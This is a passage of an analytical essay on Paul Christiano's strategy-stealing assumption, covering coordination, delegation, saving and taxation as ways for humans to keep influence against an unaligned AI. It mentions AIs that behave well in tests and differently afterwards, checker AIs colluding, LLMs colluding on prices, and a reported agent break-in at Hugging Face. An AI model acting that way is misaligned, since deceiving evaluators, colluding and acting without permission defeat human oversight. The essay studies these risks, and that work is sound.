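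Christiano also suggested gathering the resources first and holding the draw much later. In the meantime, people could become wiser and bargain over how the winner would use the resources, without knowing who that would be. This would be a good time to forbid torture, since 99 of the entrants have strong reason to agree. Someone would still have to enforce the agreement, which would be hard once the winner controlled everything.

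The hundred people could instead run the project together and take 10 each, as shareholders do. They have to trust the managers and the accounts, and their disagreements will waste some of the gains. Even if half the output were lost, each would still get five times as much as by working alone. Sharing the output works well for money or electricity, but badly if the project discovers how to make a dangerous pathogen, because nobody can divide that knowledge into a hundred shares.

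Members could deal with the pathogen by keeping control of their own shares but letting a two-thirds majority vote to forbid particular uses. They would then have to trust the losers of a vote to obey and the majority to use its power fairly. Under this rule, 67 members could stop the other 33 from using their shares for anything until they paid the majority. A fixed list of forbidden uses would prevent that, but nobody can list the dangers of technologies that don't exist yet.

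The members could also give the research to a trusted party, who keeps the pathogen's design secret and releases only the vaccines. They would then need much less trust in each other, but they would depend heavily on the trusted party, who might sell the secret or give in to a threat.

Christiano acknowledged that many of these arrangements work much better among people who have similar preferences or already trust one another to be basically cooperative. This limitation matters less than it might seem, because 99 groups of like-minded people could copy the AI's strategy even if the groups distrusted each other. The groups would need to cooperate with each other only to stop the AI.

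### An AI that enforces the treaty

Groups that distrust each other might use a version of Dai's third AI. They could jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty between them, in three stages.

1. The groups negotiate the terms and the design.
2. They build the AI at a site that all of them can monitor.
3. They hand over computers, weapons or whatever else the treaty covers a little at a time, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any stage.

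The groups now have to trust the unified AI instead of each other. They need to know that its training contained no hidden instructions, that the system in operation is the one they inspected, and that nobody has kept a secret AI outside the treaty. Inspectors can look for buildings full of chips, but they have no comparable way to check what an AI is trying to do, because it can behave well in every test and differently afterwards. If the groups have their own AIs do the checking, and some of those AIs are unaligned, the AIs could agree on a design that serves their own interests.

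The treaty AI also needs rules for changing the treaty. People will want to revise the terms as they learn more, but a faction could capture any procedure for revising them. A treaty that nobody can revise avoids this risk, but it binds everyone to the judgement of the people who signed it. The paperclip and staple AIs don't face this dilemma because neither expects its goals to change.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai raised the further difficulty that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, or that answers to someone else, because the merged system couldn't satisfy both conditions. Dai concluded that an alignment method meant to keep AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. This is a serious objection if full mergers are important. But two corrigible AIs could still give a third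 one a narrow task, such as guarding a border, without merging.

### Would unaligned AIs be unified?

So far the comparison has treated unaligned AI as one agent, which is most plausible if it consists of copies. *AGIs as collectives* gives a reason to expect copies: developers who have trained one AGI can get more work out of it by running it many times, and the copies work better if they share what they learn. One of Dai's readers quoted Nick Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that an AI with loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

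Identical copies of an AI don't always have identical interests. Copies that aim to fill the universe with paperclips all have the same goal, but if each copy aims to keep itself running, two copies that need the same computer have conflicting goals.

Models from different developers would probably have different goals. They could still merge or make a treaty, but they would have to solve the verification problem too. If they learned their values from human writing, those values might be as hard to state as people's are. Humans could also exploit conflicts between the AIs. Suppose one AI's goal is to make staples, another's is to make paperclips, and each holds 0.5% of the world's resources. Humans could offer the first AI another 0.5% in return for help against the second, but the first would have to believe the offer.

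In experiments, language models have both colluded and acted selfishly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado gave models 100 points, which they could keep or put into a pool that the researchers doubled and shared equally among the players. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, but o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20%. The group would have earned the most if everyone had contributed, so better reasoning alone didn't make the models act as one. These were small games between models playing for separate scores, so they are weak evidence of how copies with a shared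 long-term goal would behave.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a larger case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hundreds of agents can evidently work together without permission, but roughly 500 did not join, so it would be wrong to treat them all as a single mind.

### Human coordination in 2026

People made several attempts to coordinate in the same year. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI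 companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea and that Meta declined to comment.

Many people signed the letter, but their agreement was limited. The letter asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for making it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This common knowledge helps because a company is more likely to accept a limit if it knows its rivals are considering one too.

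Two months later, six American companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that they met government officials on 3 December to set its first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Auditors could give the companies some reason to trust each other if the auditors publish enough for a rival to learn of a violation.

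Cooperation between countries has gone more slowly. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover sharing methods for testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI. But the meeting came days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to AI technology (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

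These efforts aim to restrain AI development, which is harder than cooperating to gain from economies of scale. For economies of scale, people inside a company or country only need to pool their resources, which they already do, even if wastefully. Restraint requires rivals to give something up and be able to check on each other, and none of the commitments the two governments announced in 2026 provided for inspections. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

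## Values that people will not delegate

Some things lose their value, or become wrong, when an AI does them or when people do them in whatever way is most competitive. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but a weapon that waits for an officer's approval fires later than one that doesn't. Plenty of people would accept that delay even if the machine made fewer mistakes. A paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips, so it can always use the fastest method.

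### What people want to keep

Some activities matter because a particular person does them. Parents can hire a guard for their children without giving up anything they care about, but they can't hire someone to be the parent. Refusing to delegate such activities may cost surprisingly little, because once AI does every job better and more cheaply, a father could earn almost nothing in the hours he spends with his daughter.

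Refusing to delegate government puts a society at a greater disadvantage than refusing to delegate other activities, because laws affect how fast everything else grows. Carlsmith thought a century was weak evidence about which political arrangements are most competitive, though people sometimes cite the past hundred years as proof that free societies are strong. If government by machines worked better, a country whose citizens insisted on governing themselves would fall behind.

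In other cases people will let a machine do nearly all the work but want a human to make the decision. Firing someone, sending them to prison and killing them are the usual examples. A prisoner sentenced by a machine might believe that a judge would have chosen the same sentence and still object, because nobody took responsibility for it.

People also put moral limits on how anyone, human or machine, may pursue their aims. A company that won't lie to customers or exploit its workers can delegate everything to an AI that respects the same limits, but that AI has fewer strategies to choose from than a rival willing, in Carlsmith's words, to "lie, cheat, steal".

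People may also want time to think before they act. Suppose researchers invent a drug that abolishes grief. An AI could list the consequences in an afternoon, but a community might want to argue about the drug for ten years, and its members can't get the same benefit if someone else does the arguing. Carlsmith listed reflection alongside leisure, beauty and concern for the weak as things that intense competition might erode. He compared this to a demanding job that allows people only just enough holiday.

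### The cost of waiting for approval

Suppose two software companies each have half of a market. Both use equally good AI to improve their products, and each improvement pays for the next. One company lets its AI go ahead, while the other makes a manager approve every change. If the AI needs a hours for each change and approval takes h hours, the company that waits makes only a/(a + h) as many changes. Suppose growth is proportional to the number of changes, and the company that doesn't wait grows at a rate g. The other then grows more slowly by

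g × h/(a + h).

The table shows the waiting company's market share after ten years, if g is 30% a year and approval takes one hour.

| AI's time for each decision | Manager approves every decision | Manager approves one decision in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 hours | 49% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 43% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 18% | 49% |
| 6 minutes | 6% | 43% |

The manager takes an hour in every row. That delay hardly matters when the AI is slow, but it ruins the company when the AI is fast. So a rule that does very little harm today could do serious harm later without anyone changing it. Faster AI would probably raise g as well, which would make the loss larger. The last column shows how much loss the company avoids by asking for approval only when a decision is important.

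These losses build up because each change has to wait for the one before. If the changes don't depend on each other, the company can work on many at once and hire enough managers to check them. It then stays about an hour behind its rival, and the main cost of approval is the managers' wages. Courts and hospitals can often work this way.

Armed forces often can't wait for a person to approve each shot. If a missile reaches a ship four minutes after the radar detects it, and approval to shoot it down takes five, the ship may be lost. The captain can avoid this by authorising the ship's guns in advance to fire at, for example, anything that approaches at the speed of a missile. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes weapons that a person activates and that then select and attack targets by themselves. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon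 will hit, or when and where. This hardly matters on an empty ocean, where very little except a missile fits the target description, but it matters a great deal if the weapon is searching a town for armed men.

Even if approval is instant, requiring the person who gives it to understand the decision limits what an AI can do. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, but a general policy of refusing would permanently rule out a large part of what the AI could do.

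The comments on Christiano's post suggest a middle course. One reader, drawing on a distinction of Dai's, separated plans that a person can understand unaided from plans that a person can only evaluate by following some procedure with help from other AI systems. People who insist on understanding every plan can't use, and so can't steal, a strategy that is beyond human comprehension. They could approve such a strategy if they were content to evaluate it, but they would then be leaving much of the judgement to the AI systems that helped them.

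### Scruples as a handicap

Christiano doubted that wants like these would greatly affect how much influence humans end up with. He thought people's short-term preferences would mostly be compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources, though he wasn't confident. This is plausible for many ordinary wants. People want to be safe, healthy and rich, and a group that is all three is well placed to compete. Somebody who wants to raise a child or sit on a town council can do so while an AI manages their investments.

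He made an exception for scruples about how to acquire resources. If they are strong, he thought they probably do violate the strategy-stealing assumption.

Scruples apply to every deal, so the disadvantage they create compounds like a recurring alignment tax. Suppose a firm that lies about delivery dates grows by 11% a year, and an honest rival that starts at the same size grows by 10%. After 50 years, the honest firm has 39% of their combined business.

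Lying is often unprofitable, though the example assumes otherwise. Customers who receive their orders late can go elsewhere and warn others, so a reputation for honesty may be worth more than the extra sales. Honesty is a handicap mainly where the victims of a lie don't find out, or can't leave when they do. An AI much better than people at hiding its lies would find itself in those situations more often than a human fraudster does.

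Laws against fraud are a mild version of Christiano's idea that a majority could crush unscrupulous competitors, and they let honest firms survive in markets where cheating would otherwise be profitable. But the majority's own scruples can limit what it does to stop such competitors. People who refuse to read private messages will find it hard to catch a careful liar, and strict pacifists won't use force.

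The majority may also be unwilling to copy an unaligned AI's strategy. Suppose 99 human groups together hold 99% of the influence and an unaligned AI holds the other 1%. If ten of the groups refuse to exploit people and the other 89 don't mind doing so, the 89 can copy everything the AI does. Humans as a whole might then keep close to 99% of the influence, while the ten groups' share shrinks.

### Protecting the person who decides

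Scruples can be written into an AI's instructions and copied. Christiano thought it was harder to separate humans as the source of an AI's goals from humans as something the AI has to look after. If a woman tells her AI to do what she wants, the instruction can be that short only because she is there to ask. Without her, somebody would have to write down everything she values, which nobody knows how to do. The AI therefore has to keep her alive and free from manipulation because its goal depends on her answers, and it also has to keep her alive because she wants to live. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, can store its whole goal in a file and keep many copies in different places.

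If the two roles could be separated, the AI could store a record of the woman's values somewhere safe and take more risks with everything else. But a record made today leaves out whatever she would have learned later, and it is no use for decisions she wants to make herself. She has to be awake, reachable and thinking clearly when those decisions come up, which gives an enemy another target. For example, a force whose officers must approve every strike stops firing if an enemy jams their radios, even if the officers and weapons are unharmed.

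### What people refuse to hand over

Experiments suggest that this reluctance is real. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They found a machine more acceptable when it only gave advice.

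Experience with a machine can increase people's reluctance to delegate to it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it over a human than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it do better than the human. These were short experiments with much simpler systems than today's, so they are weak evidence about what people will accept after years of relying on capable AI.

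Even so, many workplaces have adopted automated tools. In an OECD survey cited by ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), 90% of American managers said they had at least one algorithmic tool for managing workers, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Several new California laws distinguish between using a tool and letting it decide. ITPro reports that lawyers there may not hand their core work entirely to AI. Hospitals and clinics may use AI for advice but may not let it replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

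The most detailed of these laws is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person has to corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

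The law requires fairly little of employers. The reviewer may use the same data the system used, so a careless reviewer could reread the score and agree with it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". The law also exempts systems that employers need to meet certain federal requirements on defence, space and aircraft.

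Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). It would also have covered hiring, evaluation, promotion and job assignments (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026).

Narrowing the bill greatly reduced the time needed to comply, because firing is rare. If a company with 1,000 employees dismisses 50 of them a year and each review takes two hours, the reviews take up about a twentieth of one manager's working time, which is too little to make any company lose its market. Reviewing every job assignment could take many managers, and the company would be closer to the one that waits for approval of everything.

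Rules on the use of force, by contrast, are moving towards delegation to AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. Humans currently start each action, but the new text describes future systems in which AI starts the action and humans monitor it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's warning that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

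So the Pentagon hadn't given up human decisions, but it expected that competition might force it to. In June a presidential memorandum gave it 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. By December it had set deadlines for establishing an autonomous warfare command, which the defence secretary had proposed two months earlier, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

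### Standing instructions, protected spheres and common rules

People who want to keep certain decisions or activities for themselves could give their AI standing instructions for everything else, like the ship's captain who approves in advance. This takes almost no time. But they then decide about types of case, and the AI decides whether a particular case belongs to the type. The instructions will also miss situations that nobody foresaw. A person can revise them later, but a rival may have exploited the gap by then. And a father who wants to bring up his daughter himself cannot do so by instructing an AI.

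He would do better with a protected sphere, a part of life that people run at their own speed while AI competes outside it. Families, schools and local government might fit inside. People would have to set aside land and energy for it and pay for its defence, and those resources wouldn't be growing. Carlsmith thought that keeping human labour important to the economy in the long run would require massive constraints on competition, and he didn't favour doing so. A sphere that covers only part of life would require fewer constraints.

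Its weakness is that its survival depends on decisions made outside it. A parliament could debate the grief drug for ten years, but it would have to answer an attack quickly. If the parliament leaves defence to machines, its citizens govern themselves only in matters that don't affect the competition.

The remaining possibility is to bind all competitors by the same rule. If both software companies have to wait for a manager, each keeps half of the market, but both grow more slowly. When the AI takes six minutes and the manager an hour, their growth falls from 30% a year to less than 3%, and any company not bound by the rule will overtake them both.

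Governments have been trying for more than a decade to agree on such a rule for autonomous weapons. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations on binding prohibitions and controls. They blamed years of stalemate largely on states that had used the consensus rule to block progress (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). In October, 163 states had supported a United Nations resolution in favor of negotiating an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

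The conference agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument that may not be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and one objection is enough to block a decision by the 128 member states. A treaty without those countries would leave some of the strongest armed forces free to use the faster weapons.

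Compliance with a treaty would be hard to check even if everyone signed it. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and A News notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could change it after they left.

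## Saving, spending and patience

Even people who delegated everything and had no scruples would still want to spend some of their resources now on food, houses and holidays. An AI that cares only about the final number of paperclips can instead put all its resources into gaining more.

Christiano gave the example of humans who own 99% of the world's resources but put only a tenth of them into influencing the long-run future, while an unaligned AI puts in all of its 1%. The humans have then invested 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI 1%, so the AI's share of long-run influence rises from 1% to 1/10.9, or about 9%. It doesn't have to be a better investor, or attack or deceive anyone, to gain this. Humans could do the same, but they would have to give up most of what they wanted the resources for.

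### Losing once or losing every year

Whether the AI's gains stop at 9% depends on how humans arrange their spending. If they put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that reinvests everything it earns, the fund grows as fast as the AI's wealth, and the ratio between the two stays at 9.9 to 1. If they spend a fraction of their wealth every year, their wealth grows more slowly than the AI's, and the loss compounds like a recurring alignment tax.

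| What humans do | Human share after 50 years | 100 years | 230 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a tenth into a fund and spend the rest at once | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Spend 2% of all their wealth every year | 97.3% | 93.1% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Put a tenth into a fund and spend 2% of the rest every year | 97.7% | 95.6% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

Spending 2% a year without a fund looks better than the first plan for about 115 years, and much worse after that.

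The effect of yearly spending doesn't always compound, though. Suppose people own 100 units, spend two units a year and never want more. At a 5% return, 40 units pay for this forever. They can reinvest the other 60, and their long-run share against the AI is still about 98%. Their share therefore depends heavily on whether their wants grow with their wealth, as people's wants mostly have so far.

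### The saving rule

Economists usually study saving with a model that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. A household decides how much to consume each year, and it discounts the satisfaction of later years at a rate ρ, its impatience. It should keep saving until the satisfaction it gives up by saving one more dollar equals the discounted satisfaction of spending that dollar, plus the return on it, later. If an extra dollar is worth c^(−θ) to someone who consumes c, this leads to the rule

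growth of consumption = (R − ρ)/θ,

where R is the return on capital after wear and tear. The number θ measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. When θ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's consumption halves what another dollar is worth to them. When θ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.

If a household lives entirely on its capital and earns a steady return R, its wealth and consumption grow at the same rate. With logarithmic utility, that rate is R − ρ, where ρ is the household's impatience, and the household spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year. Suppose humans have an impatience of 2%, the AI has none, and both earn the same return. Whatever that return is, the AI's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than the humans' wealth. If the humans start with 99% of the wealth and the AI with 1%, the AI catches up after ln(99)/0.02 years, or about 230.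 The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, suggests that savers need a return of 3–5% a year to put off consumption. If human impatience is in that range, the AI needs between 92 and 153 years.

(Taken literally, an AI with no impatience and endless opportunities would never make a single paperclip. A more sensible one would invest until growth ran out and then convert everything.)

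When growth is fast, logarithmic utility is an optimistic assumption about how much people save. With a higher θ, people who expect to be far richer next year have less reason to save, so they spend more now. The table keeps human impatience at 2% and assumes the AI reinvests everything.

| Return on capital | Humans spend each year if θ = 1 | Years until the AI draws level | Humans spend each year if θ = 2 | Years until the AI draws level |
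|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% of wealth | 230 | 3.5% of wealth | 131 |
| 30% | 2% | 230 | 16% | 29 |
| 100% | 2% | 230 | 51% | 9 |

The bottom row describes people whose consumption still rises by almost half every year. They wouldn't feel that they were losing anything.

### Selection for patience

Ramsey ended his paper by conjecturing that if households differ in patience, society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In 1980 Robert Becker proved a version of this for an economy that has stopped changing and allows no borrowing. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on their wages.

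Returns fall as capital becomes more plentiful. At some point the return is too low for the less patient households to keep saving but still high enough for the most patient one. The less patient households then run down their capital while the most patient one keeps accumulating it, until the return falls to the most patient household's rate of impatience.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that if time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's original model, the most patient household owns everything after some finite time, wherever the economy starts. The result doesn't always hold when time runs in steps. Other economists have found such economies in which wealth moves in cycles or chaotically, and one in which even the most patient household keeps running out of capital.

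These households live forever, foresee all future prices, always have labour to sell, and never become more or less patient. Truman Bewley found that if they can borrow freely, all but the most patient end up consuming nothing, because they can borrow against their future wages as well as their capital.

Patience is one of two traits that matter in the work of Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who asked which traders survive in a market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that if people can trade on every possible event, survival depends only on patience and on the accuracy of their beliefs. A draft by the same economists, *The Market Organism* (2006), puts the two into one number for each trader:

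survival index = log β − Σ p log(p/q).

Here β is the weight a trader gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's, p is the true probability of each event, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader whose beliefs are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

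Suppose the traders bet once a year on a fair coin. Believing it lands heads 60% of the time lowers a trader's index by 0.0204, and being impatient enough to spend 2% of wealth a year lowers it by 0.0202. So an extremely patient AI that made this mistake about the coin would do no better than humans who were right about it but spent 2% of their wealth a year.

Humans with good aligned AI should be able to forecast as well as a rival, but the AI can't make them as patient as the rival without changing them, because patience is part of what they want.

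Blume and Easley's result can also fail if people can't insure against or bet on some events. Attitudes to risk can then decide who survives, and the traders with the best beliefs may not be among them. The result also depends on the total available for consumption staying bounded, or at least growing slowly. *The Market Organism* warns that the conclusions may fail if this total grows too fast, as it might well in an economy run by AI.

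Under the theorems, the most patient owner gains influence, whether that owner is a human or an AI. If ten of Christiano's 99 groups reinvest everything and the other 89 spend 2% a year, the ten groups and the AI eventually hold nearly everything in equal parts, so humans keep ten elevenths. If only one group is that patient, humans keep half. Humanity's share therefore depends on its most patient members, who end up holding nearly all of it.

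### Capital ownership after automation

In an ordinary economy, wages protect people who don't save. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that wages also used to limit wealth inequality. Hammers are worth less when there aren't enough people to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

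Once machines can do all the work, returns on capital no longer fall for lack of workers, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Families that squander a fortune today can work for another one. Trammell and Patel argue that a family that did so after full automation could never recover, and neither could its heirs. They expect the future to belong to those who start out richest, save the most, restrict their own and their heirs' later choices, and take the right amount of risk.

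They take the right amount of risk to be roughly that given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the average growth rate of wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet part of a fortune, with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking a fifth of the fortune each time makes it grow by about 2% a round. Staking nothing gives no growth, and staking half shrinks the fortune by over 3% a round. A group too cautious to take such bets would fall behind as fast as one with an impatience of 2%, but an AI that staked half each time would do even worse.

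Trammell and Patel were writing about inequality between people, and much of their evidence is about who owns what now. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Large investors can also get into private firms that small savers can't. These differences needn't reduce humanity's total wealth, but they make it harder for small savers to copy an AI's investment strategy. Each of Christiano's 99 groups has as much to invest as the AI and could expect the same returns, but billions of separate savers could not unless they pooled their money.

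The prospect of automation might make people save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect control of AI labour to go to people in proportion to their wealth. Each household saves more to get a larger share. If humans are the only competitors, nobody gains on anybody else, because everyone does this, and all of them are worse off for having consumed less. But if an unaligned AI is already saving everything it has, the extra saving would protect the human share.

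Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. For that to happen, machines would have to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital would grow without limit only if its return always stayed above what savers demand, however much capital there was. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this. Technological progress could also prevent it, because an investor whose chips are obsolete in a year needs a high return just to replace them. Capital's share of income might then level off at 60% or 70%.

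If he is right, people who don't save will still have wages and could choose to save from them. But limited returns don't stop capital from moving to patient people. Returns fall in Becker's model too, and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, raises the more basic objection that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that humans will go on owning most of the capital. If AI systems can own property, he argues, the best returns will go to the systems that someone has told to pursue them, and those systems will end up with everything. An unaligned AI fits Trammell and Patel's description of the heirs rather well. It can be as patient as its goal requires, it can follow the Kelly rule exactly, and they think AI may find it easier than people do to commit to a policy. The only trait it lacks is starting out rich, since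 it has just 1% of the world's resources.

### What could interrupt the process

This takes a long time unless growth is fast, and owners seldom keep their property for 230 years. Suppose humans spend 2% of their wealth a year, the AI spends nothing, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody confiscates all the AI's property. On average, the AI's wealth then grows no faster than human wealth, and its chance of still owning anything after 230 years is about 1%. If human property faced the same risk, the AI's wealth would again grow faster on average. Whether property rights would survive at all is a separate question.

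Human owners also die, and their children may spend what they saved, so a fortune that depends on one person's patience rarely lasts. New companies have reduced old fortunes' share of wealth too, by making their founders rich, though Trammell and Patel expect that to end when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Neither kind of turnover has much effect on an AI that can run indefinitely and pass its goal to its successors unchanged.

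Some property doesn't shrink when its owner spends the income from it. If a human group owns land, and nobody can create more land, the group can consume the harvest every year and still keep its share. It loses share only if it sells the land or borrows against it. This could matter a good deal once growth has ended and everything is owned, if the owners can resist selling.

### Taxing the savers

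The most direct remedy is a tax on those who save everything, which Christiano suggests a majority could impose. Trammell and Patel point out that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue returned equally to everyone, doesn't discourage saving. That is normally an advantage, but here the tax would be useless, because an AI that consumes nothing would pay nothing.

A tax on capital works better. Suppose a government takes a fraction τ of all capital each year and gives the proceeds to people, who still spend 2% of what they own annually. Humans get back what they pay in. If A is the AI's wealth and H is human wealth, then each year

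A grows by (R − τ)A, and H grows by (R − 2%)H + τA.

The ratio A/H stops changing when it reaches (2% − τ)/τ, so the AI's share settles at 1 − τ/2%. That is half with a tax of 1% and a tenth with a tax of 1.8%. With a tax of 2% or more, the AI's share shrinks towards zero. These rates are low, and unlike a fund, the tax works without anybody saving more.

Taxing capital requires somebody to find it and collect the money. Owners can move capital out of a country just by making new investments elsewhere. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a return of 5%, someone who started with equal amounts in two countries would need about a decade to have twice as much in the one with lower taxes, and that at 100% it would take a year at most. Machines that need no local workers could also operate in international waters or in space. A country that attracted most of the world's capital with low taxes might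 soon be too strong for the others to punish.

Trammell and Patel also consider requiring everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. If that fraction were 2%, the AI would have to turn 2% of its resources into paperclips every year, and it would lose its advantage over humans who spend 2%. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could say what counts as spending, and that the rule would force people to waste enormous amounts of resources. The AI could also classify its research as consumption, a loophole Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

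### Endowments and public funds

Humans could instead save more themselves. A fund holding half their wealth would give them a long-run share of 98%, and one holding a hundredth would still give them the same share as the AI. Both results require the fund to reinvest everything. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel think this minimum will matter little when returns are many times higher. They are right about how large a foundation can grow, but its share would still fall relative to an AI that pays out nothing. A fund that started with a tenth of human wealth and paid out 5% a year would lose its lead over such an AI in 46 years, however high the return.

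Private savers may save too little, since one person's savings make almost no difference to humanity's share. Even if everyone wanted humans to keep 99%, each person might leave the saving to others. A public fund would avoid this problem by saving on everybody's behalf. At the extreme, Trammell and Patel describe a state that owns all the capital, lets AI-run businesses compete to use it, and pays its citizens an income. Whoever controlled that state would control nearly everything. A fund shared between several governments would be less dangerous.

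Voters who are impatient with their own money will probably be impatient with the fund's too. The founders could restrict withdrawals by law, as families do with trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. But a trust that also fixed the purpose of the money would lose the flexibility that makes influence worth saving. A better rule would limit how much each generation can withdraw but let it decide what the money is for.

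### Caring about the future too late

Christiano thought the simplest approach was to consider only people's preferences about the long term. People who care less than average about the long term then get less weight in the combined preferences, and an AI that cares only about the long term gets more. This may give the AI a one-time advantage, but after that, strategy-stealing works as before.

Dai called this too glib. He wasn't sure the advantage would come only once, and he thought even a single loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. After thinking longer, people might conclude that they should have put far more weight on the distant future. In Christiano's example, they would have lost about eight percentage points of that future's value because an earlier generation spent wealth on its own comforts. If that generation had invested a hundredth of its wealth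 instead of a tenth, they would have lost about half of it.

Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. An AI that acted on the preferences its users would have on reflection, as he intended, might save more than they asked it to. But if people told their AI to build them a house and it bought shares instead, they would hardly feel in control of it.

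The AI could at least warn a group that saving too much is easier to correct than spending too much. The group can spend a surplus later, but if it overspends, it can't regain its share from a rival that reinvests everything. This is a good reason to put off buying a second house, but not to put off treating someone who is ill, because that person won't be there to benefit from the savings.

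## Whether keeping a proportional share is a good enough goal

Suppose humans start with 99% of the world's resources. They save enough, their AI is as capable as its rival, and nothing else stops them from ending with 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The strategy-stealing assumption then holds, but the future may still not be good.

### The case for it

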